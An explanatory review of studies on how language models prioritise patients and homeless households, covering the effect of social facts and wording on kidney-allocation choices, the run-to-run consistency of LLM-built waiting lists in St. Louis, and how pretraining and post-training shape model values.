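Caregiving, a lower income and being a parent each moved all four models towards the patient with that attribute, even though that patient had slightly worse medical prospects. A minority background generally did the same. Veteran or first-generation status clearly moved DeepSeek but had little or no consistent effect on the other models. When Person B was an older adult and Person A a younger one, models tended to move towards Person A. Sex made no meaningful difference to any model. A check limited to characteristics that discrimination law protects would have missed two of the largest effects, those of caregiving and wealth, which Gibson and colleagues do not count as protected.

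The models put the eight facts in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.782 over the six pairs. The lowest was 0.595, between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. With only eight facts to rank, two unrelated orders would reach 0.595 between 5% and 10% of the time, so the agreement between those two models is uncertain.

The models differed much more in the size of the shifts than in their order. DeepSeek's probabilities moved furthest, followed by GPT-5-mini's. The caregiver sentence produced the experiment's largest average shift in DeepSeek, but it changed the recommendation in only 19% of DeepSeek's runs, compared with 81% of GPT-5-mini's. In some cases DeepSeek had started further below 0.5, so its probability had to rise more to change the recommendation. A hospital that followed the recommendation would see a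 bigger effect with GPT-5-mini, whereas one that fed the probabilities into a wider scoring system would see a bigger effect with DeepSeek.

### Moralised wording

Gibson and colleagues rewrote three of the facts in more morally charged language. "Lower-income" became "disadvantaged", the minority background became a "marginalized" one, and the caregiver gained "significant family responsibilities". With the new wording, more than 88% of GPT-5-mini's runs flipped for each fact. The flip rate rose from 61% to 92% for the minority background and from 68% to 94% for wealth. The starting rates are somewhat uncertain, because for the neutral wording another part of the paper reports 64% for wealth and a net rise of only 45 points for the minority background.

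The other models responded less uniformly. GPT-5.2's flip rate doubled for wealth and hardly changed for caregiving, while DeepSeek's shift for wealth changed little. Moralised wording significantly increased the average shift in all four models only for the minority background.

The researchers treat the new wording as describing the same fact with an implied preference, but it also adds information. A person can have a low income without having been disadvantaged, and "marginalized" implies that others have treated the group badly. Someone who believes medicine should help correct past injustice would have a new reason to favour Person B. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this reason from the effect of the implied preference.

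### The clinical gap and the stakes

Lowering Person B's chance of success to 78.75% widens the gap to 1.25 QALYs. Shifts and flips generally became smaller and rarer, as expected if models weigh the social fact against the medical one. In earlier trials with gaps of 2.5 and 5 QALYs, where Person B's chance of success would be 72.5% and 60%, models seldom changed their recommendation. The social facts therefore worked mostly as tie-breakers between patients with nearly equal prospects. DeepSeek was a partial exception, since caregiving and income shifted its recommendations substantially at gaps of both 0.5 and 1.25 QALYs.

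In a second, higher-stakes version of the task, the hospital had only one treatment slot left, and the patient who did not get it would go untreated. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini moved less towards Person B in this version than in the scheduling version. Kimi moved slightly less, and DeepSeek slightly more.

The two versions also differ in how many QALYs are lost by favouring Person B, the caregiver. When the hospital treats both patients, treating the caregiver first loses no QALYs unless waiting harms Person A, and the prompt mentions no such harm. When there is only one slot, choosing the caregiver loses the full 0.5 or 1.25 QALYs. The smaller shifts of the two GPT models could reflect this difference, but they could equally reflect the more serious tone of the prompt.

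### The mirror test and the null controls

In the main experiment, Person B is always second, has the worse medical prospects and receives the attribute under test. A model that simply shifted towards the second patient when asked again would therefore appear to favour caregivers. To check for this, Gibson and colleagues ran a mirror test in which Person A was the caregiver and Person B had no dependents. If the attribute causes the shift, the shift should now be towards Person A.

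GPT-5-mini moved towards Person A in all 32 combinations of fact, severity and gap. The reversal was less common in Kimi (23 of 32), DeepSeek (18) and GPT-5.2 (13). It was clearest for caregiving in every model, so the mirror test supports the main result best for caregiving. GPT-5-mini's result is slightly odd because it includes the cases in which Person A is the older adult. If age normally counts against a patient, the model should have moved towards Person B there. Some of its movement may be a general return to the patient with better medical prospects.

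The null controls tested whether a model changes its answer when it is asked again or given an irrelevant extra sentence. In one, the added sentence gave one patient an odd case number and the other an even one. In another, it stated that there was no new clinical information. A third repeated the original case word for word. None of these produced a detectable shift in any model, in either type of conversation.

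### A fact as a signal

Gibson and colleagues suggest that the same sentence has more effect after a model has already answered because three of the models infer too much from the request. When someone who already has a recommendation adds a fact and asks again, the natural inference is that the fact is supposed to matter. The researchers compare this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning because the host's choice of door is informative. In a hospital, however, a new fact may reach the model only because a clerk filled in a form.

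The moralised wording fits this explanation, since loaded language makes the sender's preference easier to infer. The case-number control is not decisive, because a model might treat the numbers as relevant and still have no basis for putting odd or even first. A more direct test would be to state in the prompt that the record system adds such notes automatically. If the shift then shrank, the models had probably been treating the note as a hint.

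DeepSeek does not fit, but research on factual questions offers a possible explanation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, usually after telling it what another model had supposedly chosen. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answers when they could see them.

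But Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. It gave contrary advice at least twice the weight that probability theory would justify, even when its first answer was visible. An ongoing conversation can thus pull a model towards both its earlier answer and whatever the user has just added. The balance might differ between DeepSeek and the other three models, though questions about latitudes are very different from questions about medical priorities. Replacing the first answer with "xx" would also be useful in the caregiver experiment, because it would remove only the earlier answer, whereas a fresh conversation also removes the effect of asking twice.

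### Whether the shift is a mistake

The word "over-infer" implies that the added fact should carry little or no weight, which is disputable. A primary caregiver's recovery also benefits their dependants. Du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, argue that benefits to third parties should count in the same way as benefits to the patient. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee followed a version of this idea when it chose patients for scarce kidney dialysis, favouring parents, the educated and the employed. Critics objected that ranking people by their value to society denies their equality. According to du Toit and Millum, American organ allocation is based only on benefits to the recipient.

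The American Medical Association agrees with the critics. Its code of ethics, in *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, rules out social worth and other non-medical characteristics as grounds for allocation. When patients do not differ substantially, the AMA calls for an objective and transparent mechanism. A gap of half a QALY out of 17 is arguably not substantial, but even then this standard would not allow caregiving to decide between the patients.

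The models' response to caregivers and their indifference to sex match the views of people surveyed in the United Kingdom, but their response to income and minority background does not. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked them who should get a ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a survey of 505 people, 57% thought that having several dependents should count in a patient's favour, and more than 75% thought that being female or belonging to a minority race should not count either way. In a separate survey with open questions, 41% named economic status as something doctors should not consider.

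The models' tendency to favour younger patients is also hard to defend here. Only 21% of respondents thought that being older should count against a patient. A younger kidney patient might gain more years than an older one, but this prompt gives both patients the same 20 QALYs.

Even if caregiving justifies a shift towards the caregiver, it does so equally whether or not the model has already answered, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini makes that shift in one conversation and hardly at all in another. A hospital would have reason to worry about this inconsistency whatever its view of caregivers. It would also want to know why a model told to focus on clinical considerations gave any weight to family circumstances.

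### Newer models and other tasks

Gibson and colleagues tried the caregiver and income facts on four newer models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the conditions most likely to produce a shift. GPT-5.4-mini shifted slightly in response to the caregiver fact, and the other three did not shift in response to either fact. These small exploratory tests show that the effect is not universal, but they do not establish that social facts never affect these models.

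Claude Sonnet 4.6 does respond to a social fact in a different medical task. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) described a single patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea, and added one sentence about the patient's circumstances, with each request made in a fresh conversation. Claude sent the patient to the emergency room in 63% of 30 runs when the patient had private insurance and in all 30 when the patient was uninsured. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the patient there in 23% of runs when the patient lived in one of the city's "nicer postcodes" and in 73% when the patient lived in public housing.

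The figures for GPT-5.4-mini do not support Wong's claim that it also sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often. The model's lowest rate (87%) and its highest (100%) were both for patients without insurance.

No other patient loses a place in Wong's task, so the choice is not an allocation decision. The added fact is also more relevant to the choice in practice. An uninsured patient may be unable to get an appointment with a specialist, which makes the emergency room a safer recommendation. Gemini rated the symptoms as almost equally dangerous for every patient and changed only its advice. Its advice also varied when the only added fact was a ZIP code. It recommended the emergency room to 75% of patients from low-income areas and 64% of those from high-income areas. None of its 2,100 explanations in that test mentioned income or location, so no one could have noticed the difference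 from the explanations alone.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied 22 models on a broader set of moral dilemmas. Each dilemma asks whether to break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, so these are not allocation decisions either. The models answered each question in a separate session. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering more vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close. Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

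Nearly all the models moved in the same direction, whereas the four in the caregiver experiment reacted differently from one another to the form of the conversation. The shared direction is not surprising, because every rewritten dilemma added a reason to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships shifted answers the most, but most models responded most to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive to context a model should be. Unlike Gibson and colleagues, who added case numbers, they did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the movement could come from changing the text at all.

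## Repeated runs and full rankings

The experiments so far involve a few people at a time, but a housing service has to rank hundreds of households. In St. Louis, about ten households a month get a referral to a housing programme while another 1,000 families wait (Gibson, 2024, *How St. Louis is using data to make its homeless services fairer*). The article is from Mastercard, which helped the city analyse its data. With so few places, if a model ranked the households differently each time, who got a referral would depend largely on luck.

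Pokharel and colleagues tested this in the second half of their study. They used questionnaire answers from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Because the records are confidential, they ran two small models on their own machines: Meta's Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek's deepseek-llm-7b-chat, with 7 billion.

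### From pairs to a waiting list

Language models are unreliable when they have to sort a long list in one go, so the researchers built each list from pairwise choices.

1. Draw the pairs. The 325 single adults form 52,650 possible pairs. A program includes each pair with a probability of 0.4, which gives about 21,000 pairs and about 130 comparisons per person.
2. Ask the model about each pair. The prompt is the one from the ten-pair experiment, with questionnaire answers in place of the short table of facts, and it asks which household to prioritise for transitional housing.
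3. Turn the choices into scores with Rank Centrality, a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, proposed for ranking anything from chess players to products.
4. Sort the households by score.

Rank Centrality works like a random walk among the households. At each step, the walk moves from household *i* to household *j* with probability

P(*i* → *j*) = *a*<sub>ij</sub> ÷ *d*

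where *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of comparisons between the two that *j* won, and *d* is the largest number of opponents that any household has. Otherwise the walk stays where it is. A household's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. A household can therefore score highly by beating many others, or by beating a few that score highly themselves.

Here is a small example with one comparison per pair.

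| Household | Beats | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | C and D | 2 | 0.3 |
| C | D | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | A | 1 | 0.2 |

D finishes above C, even though C beat D, because D's only win was against the top household.

Pokharel and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, under which the walk always leaves a household that has lost at least once. This multiplies each household's score by its number of losses before rescaling, so D would tie with A for first. On artificial data, Negahban and colleagues found that this rule kept making errors however often each pair was compared. If the first study used the rule as described, the rule probably added some noise to the lists, though less than in a list of four.

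### Two runs of the same model

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model and group, drawing new pairs each time. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two resulting lists, with 95% intervals.

| | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.56) |
| Families | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.34) |
| Young people | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

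Suppose the service could house the top tenth of the single adults, about 32 people. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about six of the top 32 people on Llama's first list would also be in the top tenth of its second list, compared with about three if the lists were unrelated.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty due to the number of households, not how much the correlation would vary if the researchers repeated the two runs. DeepSeek's correlations range from 0.03 to 0.48 across groups, which suggests that a model's repeatability on one group is a poor predictor of its repeatability on another.

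Pokharel and colleagues also looked for the questionnaire items that most influenced each list. The top five items hardly overlapped between two runs of the same model, and many were unanswered questions.

### Two official scores

The researchers compared the models' lists with two scores that St. Louis has used to set priorities. One is the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire about housing history, risks, daily life and health. It has separate versions for single adults, families and young people. For single adults, 8 or more is a high score and 3 or less is a low one. According to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), high scorers qualify for permanent housing with support, middle scorers for short-term help with housing costs, and low scorers for ordinary affordable housing.

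The other is the Risk/Medical Frailty Score (RMFS), a local survey that asks about specific illnesses as well as evictions, past homelessness and support from others. St. Louis dropped the VI-SPDAT in 2023 and now relies on the RMFS.

Neither score is a reliable measure of need. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) studied 57,767 Utah records and found that the VI-SPDAT and its longer versions gave lower scores to people of colour, men, older adults and veterans, even though these groups often faced higher risks. The RMFS avoids the bias against men and veterans, but in Mastercard's analysis Black people made up more than two thirds of the clients and only 56% of the highest scorers.

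The official tools also give inconsistent results when services repeat them. In research that Homeless Hub describes, 89% of people who took the VI-SPDAT twice got a different score. That figure counts even a one-point change, and some people's circumstances had probably changed between interviews. The interviewer also affects the score. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) summarises a Utah study in which repeat scores agreed better when the same provider did both assessments. Neither factor can explain differences between the language models' two runs, because the models read identical answers both times.

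### Agreement with the scores

The next table gives the rank correlation between each model's list and the official scores. A positive number means the model tended to put high-scoring households first.

| | Llama, run 1 | Llama, run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 | DeepSeek, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT, single adults | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.07) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.08) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.23) | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) |
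| VI-SPDAT, families | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.13) | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.29) | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24) |
| VI-SPDAT, young people | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | −0.16 (−0.24 to −0.08) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| RMFS, single adults | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| RMFS, families | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) |
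| RMFS, young people | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

All the correlations are weak, and Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models fail to capture the idea of vulnerability behind the scores. But a list that changes from run to run cannot correlate strongly with anything. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without that noise:

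corrected correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(correlation between runs)

For Llama and the single adults, this gives −0.183 ÷ √0.247, or about −0.37. It gives −0.38 for families and −0.36 for young people. These are rough estimates, especially for families, where the correlation between runs could be from 0.05 to 0.20. Still, the similar results suggest that Llama had a moderate, fairly steady tendency to put low-scoring households first, which the noise mostly hid.

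This tendency could be a value judgement. The prompt asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing and did not tell the model to choose the most vulnerable, so an outcome-oriented model would often prefer low scorers. Seven of the eight models in the ten-pair experiment, including a larger Llama, were outcome-oriented when they saw only risk labels. Alternatively, Llama-3-8B may have misread the questionnaires. Asking it both which household is more vulnerable and which should get the place would help separate the two explanations.

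### Actual placements

Caseworkers do not follow the official scores mechanically, so a model's list might match their decisions better than the scores do. The researchers checked which households had received intensive housing help: 68 single adults, 116 families and 103 young people. For each list, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen household that received this help ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. A list in random order would give 0.5.

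| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.76) | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.58) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) |
| RMFS | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) | 0.52 (0.47 to 0.58) | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) |
| Llama, run 1 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.69) | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.57) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) |
| Llama, run 2 | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.54 (0.48 to 0.59) | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.60) |
| DeepSeek, run 1 | 0.52 (0.44 to 0.60) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 0.54 (0.49 to 0.60) |
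| DeepSeek, run 2 | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.59) | 0.54 (0.49 to 0.60) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) |

Only the results for single adults show much of a pattern. For families and young people, the official scores did little better than the models, partly because placements also depend on which housing is available. These figures are therefore a weak test of whether a model's priorities match the caseworkers'.

Llama's result for single adults is puzzling because its lists tended to reverse the VI-SPDAT's order, yet both appear to predict who received help. All 18 figures in the table are above 0.5, although a list with no predictive value should score below 0.5 about half the time. Some statistical software automatically reports whichever direction gives a figure above 0.5. If that happened here, Llama's 0.62 could mean that the people who received help tended to be near the bottom of its lists.

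### Contradictions within a run

The same four researchers studied the problem again in *Can LLMs Rank?*, which separates contradictions within one run from differences between runs. The smallest possible contradiction is a circular triad, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking can be consistent with all three choices.

Circular triads can be counted from the number of wins alone. In every triple without a contradiction, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so for *n* items

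circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all items

The coefficient of consistency, written ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − circular triads ÷ maximum number of circular triads

Four items form four triples, of which at most two can be circular.

| Win counts | Circular triads | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 | 1 |
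| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 − (3 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2 | 0 |

The last row is the example with households A to D. Rank Centrality still produced a ranking there, so a ranking does not show that the choices behind it were consistent.

The inconsistency rate *r* is the number of circular triads divided by the number of triples. For long lists, ζ is approximately 1 − 4*r*. If a model chose at random in every pair, about a quarter of all triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are circular. Its ζ would then be close to 0.

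When a run covers only 40% of pairs, the researchers estimate *r* from the triples whose three pairs were all drawn. Only 6.4% of triples qualify, but that still leaves about 363,000 for the single adults.

### Differences between runs

To compare two runs, *Can LLMs Rank?* uses Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order on both lists − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical lists have a τ of 1, and unrelated lists have a τ of about 0. If τ is 0.9, the two lists put 95% of pairs in the same order.

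A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that used a new random order for each run, and followed it throughout that run, would have a ζ of 1 and a τ near 0. If a model gave the same contradictory answers in every run, its ζ would be low, but it could still produce the same list each time.

Neither measure shows whether the choices are reasonable. Suppose a model always picks the first household in the prompt, and the program always presents households in the order of the data file. Both measures would be close to 1, and the waiting list would be in file order. The second study avoids this by randomising the order within each pair, which makes such a model's choices between households effectively random and lowers ζ.

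### The most consistent model

The second study ranked the three groups from St. Louis again, along with 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. It used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a different DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| | Llama ζ | DeepSeek ζ | Qwen ζ | Llama τ | DeepSeek τ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
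| Young people | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ in each row and for the single adults, so which model is most consistent depends on the measure. DeepSeek had the lowest ζ for the single adults.

The evidence for Llama's lead in ζ is stronger than the evidence for Qwen's lead in τ. Llama's ζ is at least 0.05 higher than any other in the table, and each model's ζ changed by no more than about 0.01 between runs. Qwen's lead in τ is clear for families but tiny for young people and emergency patients, and each τ comes from a single pair of runs. The choice of measure matters for families, where Qwen contradicted itself in about 5% of triples and Llama in about 3%, but Qwen's two lists were more alike.

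The researchers also report that *r* stays about the same as the number of households grows. They contrast this with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choices, in which contradictions become rarer as more distant items join the list. This result does not show that language models violate the statistical model, because the researchers varied the number of households by drawing random subsets of the same data. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the full list, so *r* should stay the same on average whatever causes the contradictions.

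It does support the paper's practical advice to start with a trial on about 30 representative households. Asking the model about all 435 pairs of these households gives a reasonable estimate of ζ for the full list, using a small fraction of the queries the full list would need.

### Different pairs or different answers

Each run draws its own 40% of pairs, so two runs share only 16% of all possible pairs. Their lists could therefore differ even if the model always gave the same answer to the same question.

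This effect can be large on a short list. In a simulation with 30 items and fixed answers, τ was only about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs, and it rose to 1 when both runs used every pair. The researchers also tested each source of variation separately on 30 real households. They had each model judge all 435 pairs twice, so that only the answers could change, and they drew different 40% samples from one set of answers, so that only the pairs could change. In almost every case, the lists differed more when the pairs changed than when the answers did.

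But each household in those samples had only about 12 comparisons, whereas a single adult on the full list has about 130. Llama-3-8B's full-list results are directly comparable across the two studies because both used the same groups and drew 40% of pairs.

| Agreement between two Llama lists | First study (Spearman's correlation) | Second study (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.90 |
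| Families | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The gap is wider than it looks, because Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same two lists. In the second study, about 28 of the 32 single adults in the top tenth of one list would also be in the top tenth of the other. So drawing different pairs does not by itself make the lists unstable at this scale.

It matters more when a model barely distinguishes between households, which seems to have been the case in the first study. Suppose the list simply ranks people by the percentage of comparisons they win. With 130 comparisons each, chance gives that percentage a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the underlying percentages have a standard deviation of *s* points, then

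correlation between runs ≈ *s*² ÷ (*s*² + 4.4²)

A correlation of 0.25 implies a standard deviation *s* of about 2.5 points, so most people would win between 45% and 55% of their comparisons, which is close to chance. In the second study, the same model, Llama, had a ζ of 0.93 for the same group. This implies a standard deviation of about 28 points, close to the maximum of 29 for a perfectly consistent ranking. Rank Centrality does more than count wins, but the two methods gave almost equally stable lists on artificial data.

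The model's weights had not changed, so the difference must come from how the researchers used it. In the second study, they refined the prompts to improve consistency, asked for a short explanation with each answer, allowed ties and set the temperature to 0.1. They found that asking for an explanation helped, but did not measure how much each change contributed. The scoring rule may also have differed. Running the first study's prompt twice on the same pairs would show how much of that study's instability came from the model's answers.

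The question also changed, from which household should get transitional housing to which is "more vulnerable". The new prompt defines the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even after receiving help, which makes the answer a prediction. A model can consistently predict who is at risk without having a settled view of whether risk should give someone priority, so the high figures for the St. Louis groups are not evidence of a stable value judgement. The emergency prompt does ask who should go first, but it also supplies the rule for deciding, a standard five-level scale of urgency.

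Nor does the second study test whether its more stable lists agree with the official scores or with the urgency levels that nurses assigned.

### Larger models

Both ranking studies used only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that could run locally, so their results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use. The larger models in the ten-pair experiment mostly repeated their choice on a given pair, which gives some reason to expect better repeatability from larger models. But that experiment could not detect circular preferences, because each pair had different households and so no three households were all compared with one another.

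Research on other kinds of choices suggests that more capable models contradict themselves less. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare possible states of the world and found fewer circular preferences in larger models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it. The correlation between a model's general capability and its rate of circular preferences was −0.67.

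Part of that trend comes from weaker models that favour whichever option is in a particular position. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant. When the models chose between professional work tasks, the correlation among the less biased models was only −0.25, which is compatible with no relationship. Wang and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered results because, they argue, cyclic preferences are incoherent even when position bias causes them.

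Neither study involved people competing for a scarce good, and a model that rarely shows circular preferences could still produce different lists in different runs. A service with confidential records could test both kinds of consistency on a larger model without sending data to an outside company, because Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the ten-pair experiment, can be downloaded. It needs far more computing power than the models in the ranking studies.

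## Where the differences between models come from

Models from different companies differ in their training data, later training and size, so a difference in their choices could have many causes. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, while people typically offer 40% to 50%. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the very generous offers come from training on human feedback, but they did not test this, and GPT-5 mini, the least generous model, almost certainly had such training too. Training also cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and only about 20% when advising a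 person.

This evidence is correlational, since it compares finished models that differ in many ways. Interventional evidence comes from changing something about a model and checking whether its choices change. Many comparisons fall between the two.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies | The prompt | Almost everything about the models |
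| Successive versions of a model line | The developer | Data, size and every stage of training |
| Sizes within a model line | The developer and much of the method | Amount of training, and sometimes the version |
| Before and after a developer's later training | The base model | All the steps of that training together |
| Reasoning on and off | The model's weights | How much the model reasons |
| Training one model on chosen data | The starting model | Only the added training |

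Few of the more controlled comparisons concern scarce goods. Most use moral questions or games about money.

### Training data

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or written rules.

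In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of pretraining in reward models, which score answers during the post-training of other models. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model. The researchers took ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and compared which one-word answers they scored highly for questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

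The same difference appeared in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. It persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings. The base model therefore influences values even when the later training is the same. But Llama and Gemma also differ in design, so this does not show that their pretraining data caused the difference. Preferring certain words is also very different from choosing between two patients.

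*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more positive portrayals of AI to the pretraining data made models behave better on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The effect persisted through later training. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can shape how a model behaves, though again the evidence does not concern scarce goods.

### Later training

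Developers often release both a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare a model before and after post-training. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 such pairs to predict people's decisions in games. The game closest to allocation was a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide money that loses value each round. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 75 of 79 valid comparisons. The post-trained models usually did better in simple, single-round games.

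Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards how people should behave in theory, and away from the retaliation and bluffing of real bargaining. The base models were better at predicting people's decisions, and they kept most of this advantage across all the multi-round games when both versions received the same plain prompt, so the prompt format does not explain the advantage. However, the models were predicting other people's decisions, and post-training might affect their own choices differently.

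Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models' answers before and after instruction training, using questions that set cultural norms against personal preferences. Llama moved furthest towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms. Each company used its own data and methods, so "instruction training" refers to a different process for each company's models.

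In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two sets of example answers, then asking them 550 questions about contested topics. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. Most of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral, while most of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach general helpfulness, so a developer can change a model's values unintentionally.

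The next step in post-training is usually preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this step changes values little with standard datasets, because the two answers usually differ more in style than in stance. Their figures are less clear, and the effect can depend as much on the method as on the data. On climate change, two common methods, PPO and SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 and 27 points, more than the 15 points Alpaca added on immigration. A third method, DPO, raised it by 1 point. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, while PPO did not raise it.

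The effect of written rules is harder to assess. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document about how the model should behave, while other companies use different mixtures of methods. Madur (2026) compared models from five companies in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* and notes that these training differences might explain the models' moral differences, but that the comparison cannot show this. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on different rules and give both the same allocation decisions.

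The allocation experiments allow something close to a before-and-after test of training, because DeepSeek's distilled 70B model is a Llama with extra training. It responded differently from Llama 3.3 70B when the household prompts combined facts with risk labels. The extra training plausibly caused the difference, but it also taught the model to reason before answering, so the cause could be the new data, the reasoning, or both.

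### Training on people's kidney decisions

Dickerson and colleagues tested allocation more directly. They took 40 kidney allocation decisions from each of 132 people, who had chosen between patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. They used the first 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, for training and the last ten for testing.

The researchers trained four open models with low-rank adaptation, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They trained each model once on decisions between two patients and once on decisions where people could also flip a coin. The table gives the percentage of test decisions that each model predicted correctly, with two conventional statistical methods that learned only from these decisions included for comparison.

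| | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
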